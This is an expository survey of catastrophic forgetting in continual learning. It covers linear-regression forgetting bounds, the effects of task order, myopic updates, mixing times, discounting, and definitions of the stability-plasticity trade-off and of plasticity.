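Large pretrained models have both advantages and still forget, as Qwen3's losses in mathematics show. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on a seminar of 23 researchers in October 2025. The participants agreed that scale, pretraining and architecture fundamentally change the trade-off between stability and plasticity. They called for systematic studies across model sizes to find out when scale is enough to limit forgetting and when a model still needs a dedicated method.

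At the seminar, Darshan Patil reported that continued pretraining of protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, could give better results than conventional training. Joost van de Weijer, however, reported that image-generating models forgot catastrophically even after updates that required only small changes to their weights. Gido van de Ven disputed the common argument that forgetting mostly affects a network's outputs and leaves its internal representations largely intact. The loss in the representations can look small in absolute terms, but he and his colleagues found that, relative to how much the network had learned from the task, it was about as severe as the loss at the output.

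Forgetting is also harder to detect in a large pretrained model, because testing everything it can do takes a huge amount of time and compute, and a few benchmarks cover only a small part of its abilities.

### How similarity and repetition change forgetting

Linear models are simple enough for mathematicians to calculate how much a sequence of tasks will make them forget. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied a model like the one with two weights, but with any number of weights, tasks and examples. Their motivating example is a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars that trains in one country until it works well there, then moves to the next.

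They assume that some set of weights solves every task and that each task has many solutions. The model trains on each task until its loss is zero, without data from earlier tasks. Gradient descent then stops at the solution of that task closest to the weights it started from. In the two-weight example, the solutions of A form the line w1 + w2 = 1, and the closest one to (0, 0) is (0.5, 0.5). Each later task moves the weights again, to the nearest of its own solutions. The weights never get further from the common solution, but the loss on an earlier task can still rise.

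The similarity between two tasks can be measured by the angles between their inputs. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45° apart, and tasks with more examples can have several angles between them. Evron and colleagues proved that the model forgets nothing, whatever the target answers, exactly when every angle is 0° or 90°. At 0° the tasks use the same directions in the space of weights, and at 90° a weight change made for one task doesn't affect the other.

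For two tasks with a single angle θ between them, trained on in turn for k stages, the loss on the first task after training on the second is at most

(cos²θ)^(k − 1) × (1 − cos²θ)

This assumes that the data and the common solution have a size of at most 1. The worst choice of target answers reaches the limit:

| Angle between the tasks | Worst-case loss after one round (k = 2) | Worst-case loss after ten rounds (k = 20) |
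|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | practically 0 |

After one round of training on two tasks, forgetting is greatest when their sets of solutions meet at 45°. After ten rounds, it is greatest at about 13°. When the sets are almost parallel, moving from one to the other brings the weights only slightly closer to the common solution, so forgetting is small in each round but continues for many rounds.

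Experiments with neural networks have found a similar pattern after a single pass. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) mixed data from the first task into a dissimilar second task in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. Very different tasks did less harm, but only if the network represented them differently. The pattern isn't universal. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a 2013 study found that the effect of similarity varied with the activation function, the formula each unit uses to compute its output. A 2021 study again found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, when the tasks depended on similar features.

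When a model learns many tasks, their order matters. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which a model that sees each task once forgets almost everything. Each task closely resembles the one before, so the weights move only slightly towards values that solve every task, and the last task is nearly at right angles to most of the others. But if the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or come in random order, forgetting eventually falls towards zero. For random order, their upper bound on forgetting was proportional to d/k, where d is the number of weights and k the number of training stages. With a million weights, this bound guaranteed almost nothing until several million stages had passed.

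In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) later removed the dependence on the number of weights, proving that forgetting falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/4). They also showed that a random task order is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence, even if no task repeats.

Halving the guaranteed limit takes 16 times as many tasks at a rate of 1/k^(1/4), but only twice as many at 1/k, the best rate any method can guarantee. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) reached 1/k by adding a penalty for moving away from the previous weights and strengthening it over time. Whether plain training could do as well remained an open question until 2026.

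The answer came from work on Stefan Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving systems of equations. The method takes one equation at a time and moves to the nearest solution to that equation. This is the same procedure as learning a sequence of tasks with one example each. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proved a convergence rate slightly better than 1/k^(3/4). Two months later, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proved the optimal rate of 1/k. Gemini Deep Think suggested the key inequality, and ChatGPT Pro proved it.

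Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave an explicit upper bound on forgetting for tasks with any number of examples. They measure forgetting on a task as half the squared distance from the current weights to the task's nearest solution. If the tasks come in random order and share a solution, the expected forgetting after k tasks is at most 10D²/k, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the shared solution. For D = 1, forgetting can never exceed 0.5, so the bound is informative only after more than 20 tasks. After 1,000 tasks, the bound is 0.01.

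Random order is not always best. Yu (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, explains why taking the equations in a fixed cycle is faster when they are weakly correlated. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examined orderings that always pick a next task very different from the current one. In linear regression, these orderings can fail if tasks cannot repeat, but they are guaranteed to converge if tasks can.

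Real data may violate both main assumptions. Tasks can contradict each other, so no weights solve them all, and data often arrive in an order the developer cannot choose. The linear results apply directly only to very wide networks that behave almost linearly as their weights change. In the classification experiments of *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, greedy orderings beat random order at every strength of the penalty for moving away from earlier weights. Without the penalty, performance collapsed under every ordering.

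## Myopic updates: what the training objective leaves out

In the two-weight example, A's loss rose while the model trained on B, but the updates depended only on B's example. Such updates are myopic because they improve performance on the current data without accounting for the data expected later. Khetarpal and colleagues argue that myopic updates lead naturally to catastrophic forgetting. Their argument starts with reinforcement learning, whose objective already covers the whole future.

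### What the episodic objective drops

In a continuing environment, the agent tries to maximize its expected discounted return from the current state onwards:

J_continuing = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows its policy. The sum includes rewards from every task the agent will still meet. The episodic objective stops at the end of the round, H steps away:

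J_episodic = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(H−1) R_H]

The episodic objective therefore leaves out a tail:

J_continuing − J_episodic = E[γ^H R_(H+1) + γ^(H+1) R_(H+2) + …]

The discounted reward after the round ends can be large. With a reward of 1 at every step, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left in the round, it makes up about 37 of the continuing return of 100.

Ignoring later rounds does no harm when all rounds come from the same distribution. But if the agent plays many rounds of one task before the next task begins, most later rounds will be unlike the current one. Training on the episodic objective, which counts only the current round, then improves performance on the current task no matter how much it worsens performance on the others.

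In principle, the continuing objective could also settle the stability-plasticity dilemma, because under it old abilities matter in proportion to how much of the expected future resembles the past. The agent cannot observe the future, so it has to estimate that proportion, and the estimate determines whether an old task is worth protecting at all.

Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives a taxi. Traffic and demand differ between the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening rush, and these conditions recur daily. An agent that learns only from the current condition makes many updates in a row for the morning rush, without accounting for how they will affect its driving in the evening. Because each condition lasts for hours, the agent is more likely to forget the others.

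An agent could balance its updates if it accounted for the constant share of its future that each condition takes up. Suppose the morning rush fills three hours of a twelve-hour shift. At 8 a.m., a balanced update would give the morning rush a weight of 0.25 and all other conditions together a weight of 0.75, whereas a myopic update gives the morning rush a weight of 1. The balanced update requires evening data in the morning, which is one reason to use replay (training on stored or regenerated old examples together with new ones).

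### How stochastic gradient descent loses the later terms

Khetarpal and colleagues extend the argument to supervised learning by treating it as a special case of reinforcement learning in a continuing environment. The action is the network's prediction, which is deterministic. The state consists of the input and the correct answer, but the network receives only the input. The reward is the negative loss, and the predictions do not affect which example comes next.

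Let ℓ₀(w) be the loss on the current example when the network has weights w, ℓ₁(w) the loss on the next example, and so on up to ℓ_T(w), the last example the network will ever meet. Without discounting, the long-run objective is to minimize

J(w) = E[ℓ₀(w) + ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓ_T(w)]

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so

J(w) = E[ℓ₀(w)] + E[ℓ₁(w)] + … + E[ℓ_T(w)]

If the data distribution never changes, all T + 1 terms are equal, and

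J(w) = (T + 1) × E[ℓ₀(w)]

The factor T + 1 does not affect which weights are best, so minimizing the expected loss on current data also minimizes the loss over the network's lifetime.

If the distribution changes, the terms differ, and the last simplification fails:

J(w) = E[ℓ₀(w)] + (E[ℓ₁(w)] + … + E[ℓ_T(w)])

Stochastic gradient descent still follows the gradient of the first term alone. The long-run gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the terms, and those of the bracketed terms may point the other way. Khetarpal and colleagues conclude that the method can cause a model to forget old knowledge when old kinds of data are absent now but will return later. The step that fails is treating all the terms as equal. They instead attribute the failure to a limit on splitting the expected value of a sum, but that split is valid for any distribution.

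The formula uses the same weights w for every later example, so J(w) is the future loss of a network that stops learning now. A network that keeps learning will have different weights when the later examples arrive, so its losses can be much lower or higher.

### An example with one weight

Suppose that a model has a single weight w, which is also its prediction. The right answer is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, and the loss is half the squared error. Task A will supply 90% of future data and task B 10%, so the long-run loss per example is

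L(w) = 0.9 × ½w² + 0.1 × ½(1 − w)²

Its slope is w − 0.1, so the best single weight is 0.1.

| Weight | Loss on A | Loss on B | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained on A until it is solved) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 (best single weight) | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 (both tasks weighted equally) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 (trained on B until it is solved) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

A learner that stops after a long stretch of B has a long-run loss of 0.45, ten times the minimum. During that stretch, the slope of the current loss is w − 1, which is negative for any weight w below 1, so each step raises the weight. The slope of the long-run loss is positive above 0.1, so between 0.1 and 1, every step that improves the model on B increases its long-run loss.

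To reach the minimum loss, a learner must weight the tasks in the right proportions as well as remember both. The row for equal weights shows that a learner that gave A and B the same importance would settle at 0.5 and have nearly three times the minimum loss.

The comparison changes if the learner never stops learning. Suppose 900 steps on A alternate with 100 steps on B, and the learning rate is 0.1. After each switch, the error shrinks by a tenth per step, so the total loss while the model adapts is about 2.6. With two switches per 1,000 steps, the average loss is about 0.005 per step, far below the 0.045 of the best fixed weight. Forgetting adds little loss here because the learner relearns each task within a few dozen steps. It would add far more for a large network that needs many thousands of examples to relearn a task.

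If the stretches shrink to nine steps on A and one on B, the same learner's weight moves only between about 0.06 and 0.15, and its average loss is 0.0495, close to that of the best fixed weight. Each update is as myopic as before, but the weight moves so little within a stretch that the errors of successive updates mostly cancel. On the long stretches, a learning rate of 0.0001 would also keep the weight near 0.1, but the weight would take tens of thousands of steps to get there. The amount of forgetting therefore depends on how fast the network learns relative to how long the data stay the same.

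A learner that knew the schedule could do better than any of these by using w = 0 during A and w = 1 during B, so the weight of 0.1 is best only for a learner that cannot tell which task it faces. *Prospective Learning* (2024) gives a formal objective that allows this switching. A prospective learner uses past data to minimize its expected cumulative loss on future data, and its predictions may depend on the time. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) weights the future losses so that some moments can count for more than others, and extends the approach to learners whose actions influence what happens.

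### Mixing times and the wait for a fair sample

We could write down the long-run objective if we knew how often each task would recur, but an agent usually has to learn this by acting. If it follows a fixed policy for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state usually settles into a steady-state distribution. The mixing time is how long it must act before its experience resembles that distribution.

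More exactly, the mixing time is the smallest number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probabilities of where the agent will be are within a tolerance ε of the steady-state ones. The difference is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any event, and by convention ε is ¼. Suppose that an environment has two tasks and switches between them with probability 0.001 at every step, so that a stretch lasts 1,000 steps on average. In the long run, the agent spends half its time on each. If it starts in task A, the probability that it is still or again in A after h steps is

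½ + ½ × 0.998^h

This falls to 0.75 after 347 steps, so the mixing time is 347 steps. For a tolerance of 0.05, it is 1,151 steps. If the stretches were ten times as long, both mixing times would be about ten times as long.

*Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain why continual learning gets harder as problems grow. In its analysis, tasks are regions, like the delivery robot's seasons, of one large environment with unchanging rules. The agent stays in one region for a long time before moving to another.

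"Continual Learning in Environments with Polynomial Mixing Times" proves that in any family of environments that grows in a certain regular way, the mixing time of the best policy grows at least in proportion to the number of states to the power 1/n. Here n is the number of quantities, such as the length of a room or the number of tasks, that describe the environment's size. The proof depends on how long an agent stays in a region. The agent can leave only from the border, so its average stay is at least the time it spends in the region divided by the time it spends on the border. A square room of 10 × 10 cells has 100 cells, 36 of them on the border. If the agent spends equal time in every cell, its average stay is at least 100/36, or about 2.8 steps. A room of 100 × 100 cells has 10,000 cells, 396 of them on the border, so the minimum rises to about 25 steps, roughly nine times as long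 for a hundred times as many states.

An agent needs states in their steady-state proportions to estimate its policy's average reward without bias. Collecting them takes roughly one mixing time, and the agent has to start again whenever it changes its policy. A run of 10 million steps therefore allows about 10,000 unbiased updates if the mixing time is 1,000 steps, but only one if it is 10 million. Practitioners cannot wait that long, so they update earlier, from data in which the current task is overrepresented.

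Many algorithms avoid the wait by bootstrapping, which means estimating a state's value from the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. Riemer and colleagues argue that this only shifts the delay to updating the value estimates. The policy changes while the agent is learning, so the next state's estimated value may reflect an older policy, and bringing all the estimates up to date takes a time that depends on the mixing time.

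Bootstrapped values cause a further problem when the agent uses them to choose better actions. The agent compares the actions available in one state by assuming it will follow its old policy afterwards. This comparison captures the temporary effects of a new action, but it always uses the old policy's long-run proportions of time spent in each state. Switching to an action that looks better can therefore make the long-run part of the value worse. Standard theory still guarantees that such methods eventually reach the best policy, but they may get there slowly.

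An agent with few unbiased updates can still succeed. In the one-weight example, biased updates did well when the weight moved little within a stretch. But keeping that movement small requires a lower learning rate as the mixing time rises, which slows learning.

Riemer and colleagues measured mixing times in practice by running high-performing trained policies on a sequence of Atari games that switched in random order. They defined the mixing time as how long an agent must play before its average reward stays within a given percentage of the true long-run average. At a tolerance of 10%, with 1,000 steps on each game before a switch, the mixing time grew in proportion to the number of games, which ranged from two to six. With seven games, it also grew in proportion to the number of steps between switches, which ranged from 1,000 to 30,000.

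Experiments on continual learning often use six Atari games with 50 million steps on each. Extrapolating from their own results, Riemer and colleagues estimate that an agent would need about 15 billion steps, or fifty rounds of all six games, to measure its average reward to within 5%, and about 5 billion steps to measure it to within 10%. Published agents play each game far less, and their learning curves typically show large peaks and valleys, which Riemer and colleagues attribute to myopic bias towards the current game.

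The estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, since 50 million steps is more than 1,600 times the longest stretch tested. Random order also lengthens the wait because some games come up too often for a long time, whereas a fixed rotation gives each game its exact share every round. Because the policies were already trained and did not change, the measurements reflect the difficulty of evaluating a policy across many tasks, not forgetting.

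### Discounting as a second source of myopia

The continuing objective of Khetarpal and colleagues includes a discount factor, γ. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that discounted agents fail to optimize behaviour on timescales longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If the taxi agent makes one decision a minute, then during the morning rush it gives a fare in the evening rush, eight hours later, a weight of 0.99^480, or 0.8%. An agent that maximized this objective perfectly could therefore still let its evening driving get worse.

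*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives another example like that of the patient and impatient policies. An agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take the same time, the second earns twice as much in the long run. But when the agent chooses, the later reward is worth 2γ⁵, which is 0.66 at γ = 0.8 and 1.18 at γ = 0.9, so an agent with γ = 0.8 never takes the second route.

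A discount factor γ closer to 1 would solve the problem in theory. Every environment with finitely many states and actions has a critical value of γ above which the best discounted policy also has the highest average reward. But this value depends on how long actions take to have consequences and is related to the environment's largest mixing time, which the agent does not know in advance. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1.

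They also raise an objection that matters particularly for networks with shared weights. The usual definition calls a discounted policy optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy in every state. A lookup table can always represent such a policy, but a network generally has to do worse in some states to do better in others, and the definition does not specify which states matter more. The average reward does, because it weights each state by how often the agent visits it. The learner in the one-weight example needed the same information to choose 0.1 instead of 0.5.

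Riemer and colleagues therefore recommend the average reward as the objective for continual reinforcement learning. Experiments give some support for counting rewards beyond the end of an episode. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) converted standard simulated-robot and Atari environments into continuing tasks. A robot that fell, for example, returned to its starting position with a penalty of 10, and later rewards still counted. When tested on the continuing tasks, agents trained on them outperformed agents trained with the same algorithms on the episodic versions. They earned more by choosing rewarding actions that caused more frequent resets, whereas in an episodic task a fall ends the rewards.

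The same experiments show why the episodic objective has remained popular. The algorithms did significantly worse in robot tasks without resets than in those with resets. Some agents got stuck in a poor position and did not explore enough to get out. Others wandered into increasingly unfamiliar states. One simulated swimmer kept turning until the angle of its front tip reached about −50 radians, roughly eight full turns, and the network had to treat each new angle as a new situation.

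All the algorithms also did poorly with large discount factors. One reason is that a constant reward of 1 adds 1/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so the differences in value that determine which action to choose become small by comparison. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward improved all the algorithms. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply.

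Removing the discount factor altogether also creates a problem. Discounting multiplies an error in the estimated value of the next state by γ, so errors shrink with every round of updates. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) explains that this shrinking is no longer guaranteed without a discount factor. Researchers therefore commonly assume limits on mixing times, and their guarantees depend on those limits. The paper's remedy is to keep the agent's policy close to a reference policy that mixes well. *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops an algorithm that does not need to know the mixing time beforehand. The average reward matches a long-run goal better, but slow mixing still makes it hard to maximize.

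### Does myopia cause forgetting?

A myopic learner need not forget. Suppose that the learner in the one-weight example has a lookup table with one entry for A and another for B. Training on B then changes only B's entry, so a myopic update does A no harm. After training on each task in turn, the long-run losses are:

| | One shared weight | A separate entry for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic updates, ending on B | 0.45 | 0 |
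| Long-run objective | 0.045 | 0 |

The table works only because the learner knows which task it faces. Myopic updates do nothing to protect old knowledge, which disappears quickly because the weights are shared. Myopia or weight sharing alone causes much less forgetting. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise notes that interference typically causes significant forgetting only when consecutive examples are related.

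Riemer and colleagues tested the effect of myopia in a simulated grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells. The agent always started in the same corner and could move one cell up or down in each dimension. Each task was to reach a particular goal cell, so there were 1,000 possible tasks. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and received the agent's position and the goal as input. A move towards the goal earned a reward of 1 and any other move earned 0, so a perfect policy averages 1 and random moves average 0.5.

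The experiments varied the number of goals from 1 to 1,000 and changed the goal every 100 to 10,000 steps, or after every round in a comparison condition. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 300 runs. The network learned a single goal almost perfectly, but with many goals and long stretches on each, it ended up little better than random. The longer the stretches, the fewer goals it took for performance to reach its lowest point.

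This pattern fits the theory, but forgetting isn't the only explanation. When the goal was due to change every 10,000 steps, the run ended before the first change, so the network trained on only one goal. Its average performance over as many as 1,000 goals therefore depended almost entirely on goals it had never seen. With changes every 1,000 steps, it saw at most ten goals. Performance also fell in the comparison condition as the number of goals rose from 1 to 30, although the network never trained on one goal for longer than a round at a time. It then recovered, probably because new goals increasingly resembled old ones. Some of the difficulty therefore came from learning many goals with one small network in little time.

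The experiment also used a discount factor of 0, so the agent considered only the immediate reward of each move. This was the right choice because every useful move was rewarded immediately, but it means the results don't show the effects of discounting. The published measure is the average reward at the end of training, which can't distinguish forgetting a goal from never learning it. Scoring each goal immediately after the network had trained on it would have separated the two.

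Riemer and colleagues' experiments with lookup tables come closer to separating the effects of myopia from those of shared weights. The environment had 16 rooms of 5 × 5 cells, and the agent moved to the next room after a fixed number of steps. Their method learned a model of the environment, used it to calculate the steady-state distribution for each possible change of policy, and chose the change with the highest average reward. They measured regret, the difference in reward per step between the best policy and the agent. When the agent stayed longest in each room, the method's regret was 0.047 after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.185 for Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping algorithm, and 0.140 for Dyna, which combines Q-learning with a learned model.

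Estimating the long run directly can thus help even where shared weights cannot cause forgetting. Q-learning's regret did not increase with longer stays. It was 0.243 with the shortest stays and 0.185 with the longest, as expected if long stays harm learning mainly through shared weights. Direct estimation requires solving a system with one equation per state, which is easy for 400 states but impractical for an Atari game.

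Other researchers have kept the same objective and reduced the sharing of weights. Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, converted a network's inputs into a much longer list of numbers before training. This reduced interference in prediction tasks and made reinforcement learning agents learn faster and depend less on the exact training settings. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts a neural-network agent with one that uses tile coding, which divides the states into fixed overlapping patches and gives each patch its own weight, so an update affects only nearby states. The paper attributes the interference in its example to the neural network. Since the updates in these studies remained just as myopic, the results support the view that sharing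 is necessary for rapid forgetting.

However, a network trained with myopic updates on shared weights can sometimes recover old knowledge before it sees the old data again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles. They took ten steps of plain gradient descent on each article in a fixed order and went through the sequence five times. In the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as usual while the model trained on the others, but it peaked at around the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass.

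The updates did not take the next article into account. Yang and colleagues found signs that the model had come to represent neighbouring articles more similarly, so that training on one also helped with those near it in the order. When they reversed part of the order, training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it, which supported this explanation. The fixed order was essential. When they shuffled the articles in each pass, the loss on the first one kept rising until the model trained on it again. The loss on each article just before the model trained on it averaged 1.03 over the last four passes with the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling.

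The effect was weak in a model with 160 million weights and much stronger in one with 410 million. It also appeared in some image models and in networks trained from scratch, though networks trained from scratch showed it less strongly than pretrained ones. A large network can therefore adapt to a predictable order of future tasks, even though its training objective ignores them, but only after the sequence has repeated. If a stream visits each task only once, the network has no repeated order to learn.

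## The trade-off between stability and plasticity, and when forgetting is right

Under the long-run objective, an old ability is worth keeping only to the extent that the network will need it again, so a network that encounters each task only once may gain nothing by remembering it. Average accuracy and the usual forgetting scores don't account for this, because they give a task that will never return the same weight as one that returns every day.

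### How researchers frame the trade-off

Khetarpal and colleagues weight the past and the present by how well each represents the future, so their rule doesn't protect a task that the agent has no evidence it will meet again. If the taxi agent's city closed its airport for good, the agent could forget how to do airport pickups without losing any future reward.

Their review lists keeping previously learned abilities as one of seven properties of a good continual learner, but it also says it is not clear whether an agent must perform well on every task it has seen. Its example is a person who learns tennis when young and may play badly later in life for lack of practice. Under the weighting rule, forgetting how to play is a mistake only if the person will want to play again.

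Pan and colleagues judge an agent on its whole task history, so old tasks count whether or not they return. They describe the aim of the field as a triangular balance of stability, plasticity and a third requirement, scalability, which is the ability to learn many tasks with limited memory and computation. Without limits on resources there would be no trade-off, because an agent could store all its data and train a separate model for every task.

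*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties an agent should have. One is to retain useful abilities while remaining able to learn, revise and relearn. Another is to stay within explicit limits on storage, model size and computation, and choose what to preserve and what to release. These are weaker requirements than good performance on every past task, because an agent can meet them while forgetting, provided it forgets the right things.

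Meinert and colleagues also want stricter tests, in which the agent has one uninterrupted lifetime with no resets and no signal that a task has changed. Experimenters often tune an agent's settings over complete lifetimes, which can give it information that an agent with a single lifetime could not have. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten properties together.

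### Average reward with limited computation

A list of desirable properties does not tell a developer how much of one to give up for another. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a single objective. The agent should maximize its average reward over an endless future, subject to a limit on how much it can compute at each step:

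maximize lim inf (1/T) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T grows, subject to the computational limit

The lim inf (limit inferior) is the lowest level that the running average keeps coming back to. The formula uses it instead of an ordinary limit because the average might keep rising and falling without settling on one value.

Their running example is an agent that predicts the next day's electricity price. A simple version trains a new network from scratch every month on the previous twelve months of data. It deliberately discards older data, which can be sensible because recent prices may predict better than old ones. But it wastes the computation spent on earlier networks and cannot learn anything that requires more than a year of data.

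Under the average-reward objective, remembering matters only if it improves later decisions. Kumar and colleagues therefore write that forgetting information that will not recur "is not 'catastrophic'". Even forgetting something that does recur may do little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. They give the example of a competent software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and picks it up again for a year-long project. Predicting how the stream will change also helps the agent decide what to keep. For example, questions about ice cream return every summer, while interest in an elected official fades when the term ends.

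The agent has to choose what to learn and what to keep because its computation is limited. With unlimited computation and memory, it could retrain its network from scratch on all its data after every new example, which would prevent both forgetting and loss of plasticity. With a weekly budget of operations, it cannot retrain a large network every day.

Kumar and colleagues define two ways an agent can choose badly what to remember. Catastrophic forgetting is ejecting useful information from memory, and implasticity is forgoing useful new information. They measure both in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

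Suppose an agent can store only one bit. On Monday it learns whether gate 1 is open, on Tuesday it learns whether gate 2 is open, and on Wednesday it needs to know about one of them. If it overwrote Monday's bit and needs gate 1, the missing bit counts as forgetting, and if it kept Monday's bit and needs gate 2, the missing bit counts as implasticity. When both gates are equally likely to matter, the agent lacks half a bit on average whichever bit it stores. When gate 2 matters 90% of the time, the best agent overwrites Monday's bit and lacks 0.1 bits on average, all through forgetting. An agent that keeps Monday's bit forgets nothing but lacks 0.9 bits on average, so the best agent can have a worse forgetting score than a bad one.

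In a network, the learning rate affects both kinds of error. A single weight that tracks a changing value through noisy measurements loses most of what it held if the learning rate is high, and takes in little from each new measurement if the rate is low. If the value drifts at random and λ is the variance of its drift per step divided by the variance of the noise, the best constant rate is

η = (√(λ² + 4λ) − λ) / 2

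For λ = 1 this gives 0.62, and for λ = 0.01 it gives 0.095. The learner should forget more when the world changes faster relative to the noise. Kumar and colleagues analyze a similar one-weight learner and find that the best learning rate does not depend on how much information the learner can hold.

The average-reward objective ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent that acts badly for its first 10,000 steps scores as well as one that never does. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this matters less when the environment keeps changing, because a slow learner then loses reward after every change. In one of their examples, an agent chooses which of two coins to toss, and a new coin with a different bias may replace either one before any toss. If the chance of replacement is 1% per step, a coin tossed 100 steps ago has a 37% chance of still being in use, and one tossed 500 steps ago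 has less than a 1% chance. The agent does best by learning about new coins quickly and giving old tosses little weight.

### Agents that never stop learning

In ordinary machine learning, a learner closes in on a fixed answer and can then stop. In 2023, David Abel and colleagues proposed a definition of continual reinforcement learning that, as Meinert and colleagues summarize it, covers problems in which the best agents must keep learning indefinitely.

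Whether a problem meets this definition depends on which agents a developer can build. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with electricity prices that alternate between two seasonal patterns each year. A large network that receives the season as an input can learn both patterns and then has nothing more to learn. A network too small to hold both does best by relearning each pattern when its season arrives. The prices behave identically in both cases, but this is a continual learning problem only for the small network. They compare the small network to a person who forgets how to fill in a tax form and works it out again every year.

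In July, the large network would pass a test on winter prices and the small one would fail, but the large network uses more computation and memory. A forgetting score doesn't measure whether those extra resources are justified.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, formalize endless learning for agents that account for risk as well as average reward. They require the agent to work with finite memory and new observations to influence its behaviour infinitely often. They show that a measure of risk at one fixed date cannot meet both requirements. If the date is finite, later observations cannot affect the measure, and as the date approaches infinity, computing the risk requires infinite memory.

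### Plasticity as a flow of information

Requirements like this need a definition of how much observations influence an agent. Abel and colleagues supplied one in 2025. They define plasticity as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. The building block is mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Over n steps, the flow from observations O to actions A is

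I(O → A) = I(O₁; A₁) + I(O₁, O₂; A₂ | A₁) + … + I(O₁, …, O_n; A_n | A₁, …, A_(n−1))

The vertical bar means "given". Each term measures how much information the observations so far give about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions give. The agent's plasticity is the largest value of this sum over a chosen set of environments.

An agent that watches ten fair coin flips and repeats each result as its action has a plasticity of 10 bits. An agent that always chooses the same action has none, and neither does an agent that chooses at random, because its actions, though unpredictable, don't depend on what it sees.

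The coin-copying agent never learns anything, however. The definition measures how strongly an agent responds to its observations, and a fixed rule can respond strongly, whereas plasticity usually means the ability to go on learning new things. Rojas and Lee bring the two meanings closer by choosing the set of environments to include a base environment and altered versions of it, so that plasticity becomes a capacity to adapt to changes. But an agent that only reacts can still have a high score, because the definition takes the largest value across the environments. Rojas and Lee interpret the stability-plasticity dilemma as the problem of finding the right amount of plasticity, which the definition does not determine.

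Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how an agent could maximize this kind of plasticity. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as what the agent gains now plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Theirs is

V(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γ V(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the new state and a′ is the next action. π is the policy's probability of choosing a′ after seeing the new state, and q is the probability of a′ before the new state is known. The maximum is over policies. If two new states are equally likely and the agent takes a different action in each, then π = 1 and q = ½, and with logarithms to base 2 the agent gains log 2 = 1 bit. If only one state can follow, the agent gains nothing, because it learns nothing new from observing that state.

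Lucas and Precup proved that each round of updates with this equation shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ. At γ = 0.9, 66 rounds cut the error to less than a thousandth of its initial size. They also proved that the agent never needs to choose its actions at random, which reduces the search to a finite number of combinations. Four actions and ten possible next states still give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, but their algorithm discards most of the inferior ones early.

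They then ran the equation in small simulated environments, with plasticity as the only reward. In one with two states and two actions, the agent reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity per step, close to the maximum of 1. Its empowerment was zero. Empowerment measures the opposite flow of information, from actions to later observations, and so how much control the agent has. In another environment, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where its actions worked reliably or to one where every action moved it to a random place, and it chose the random room.

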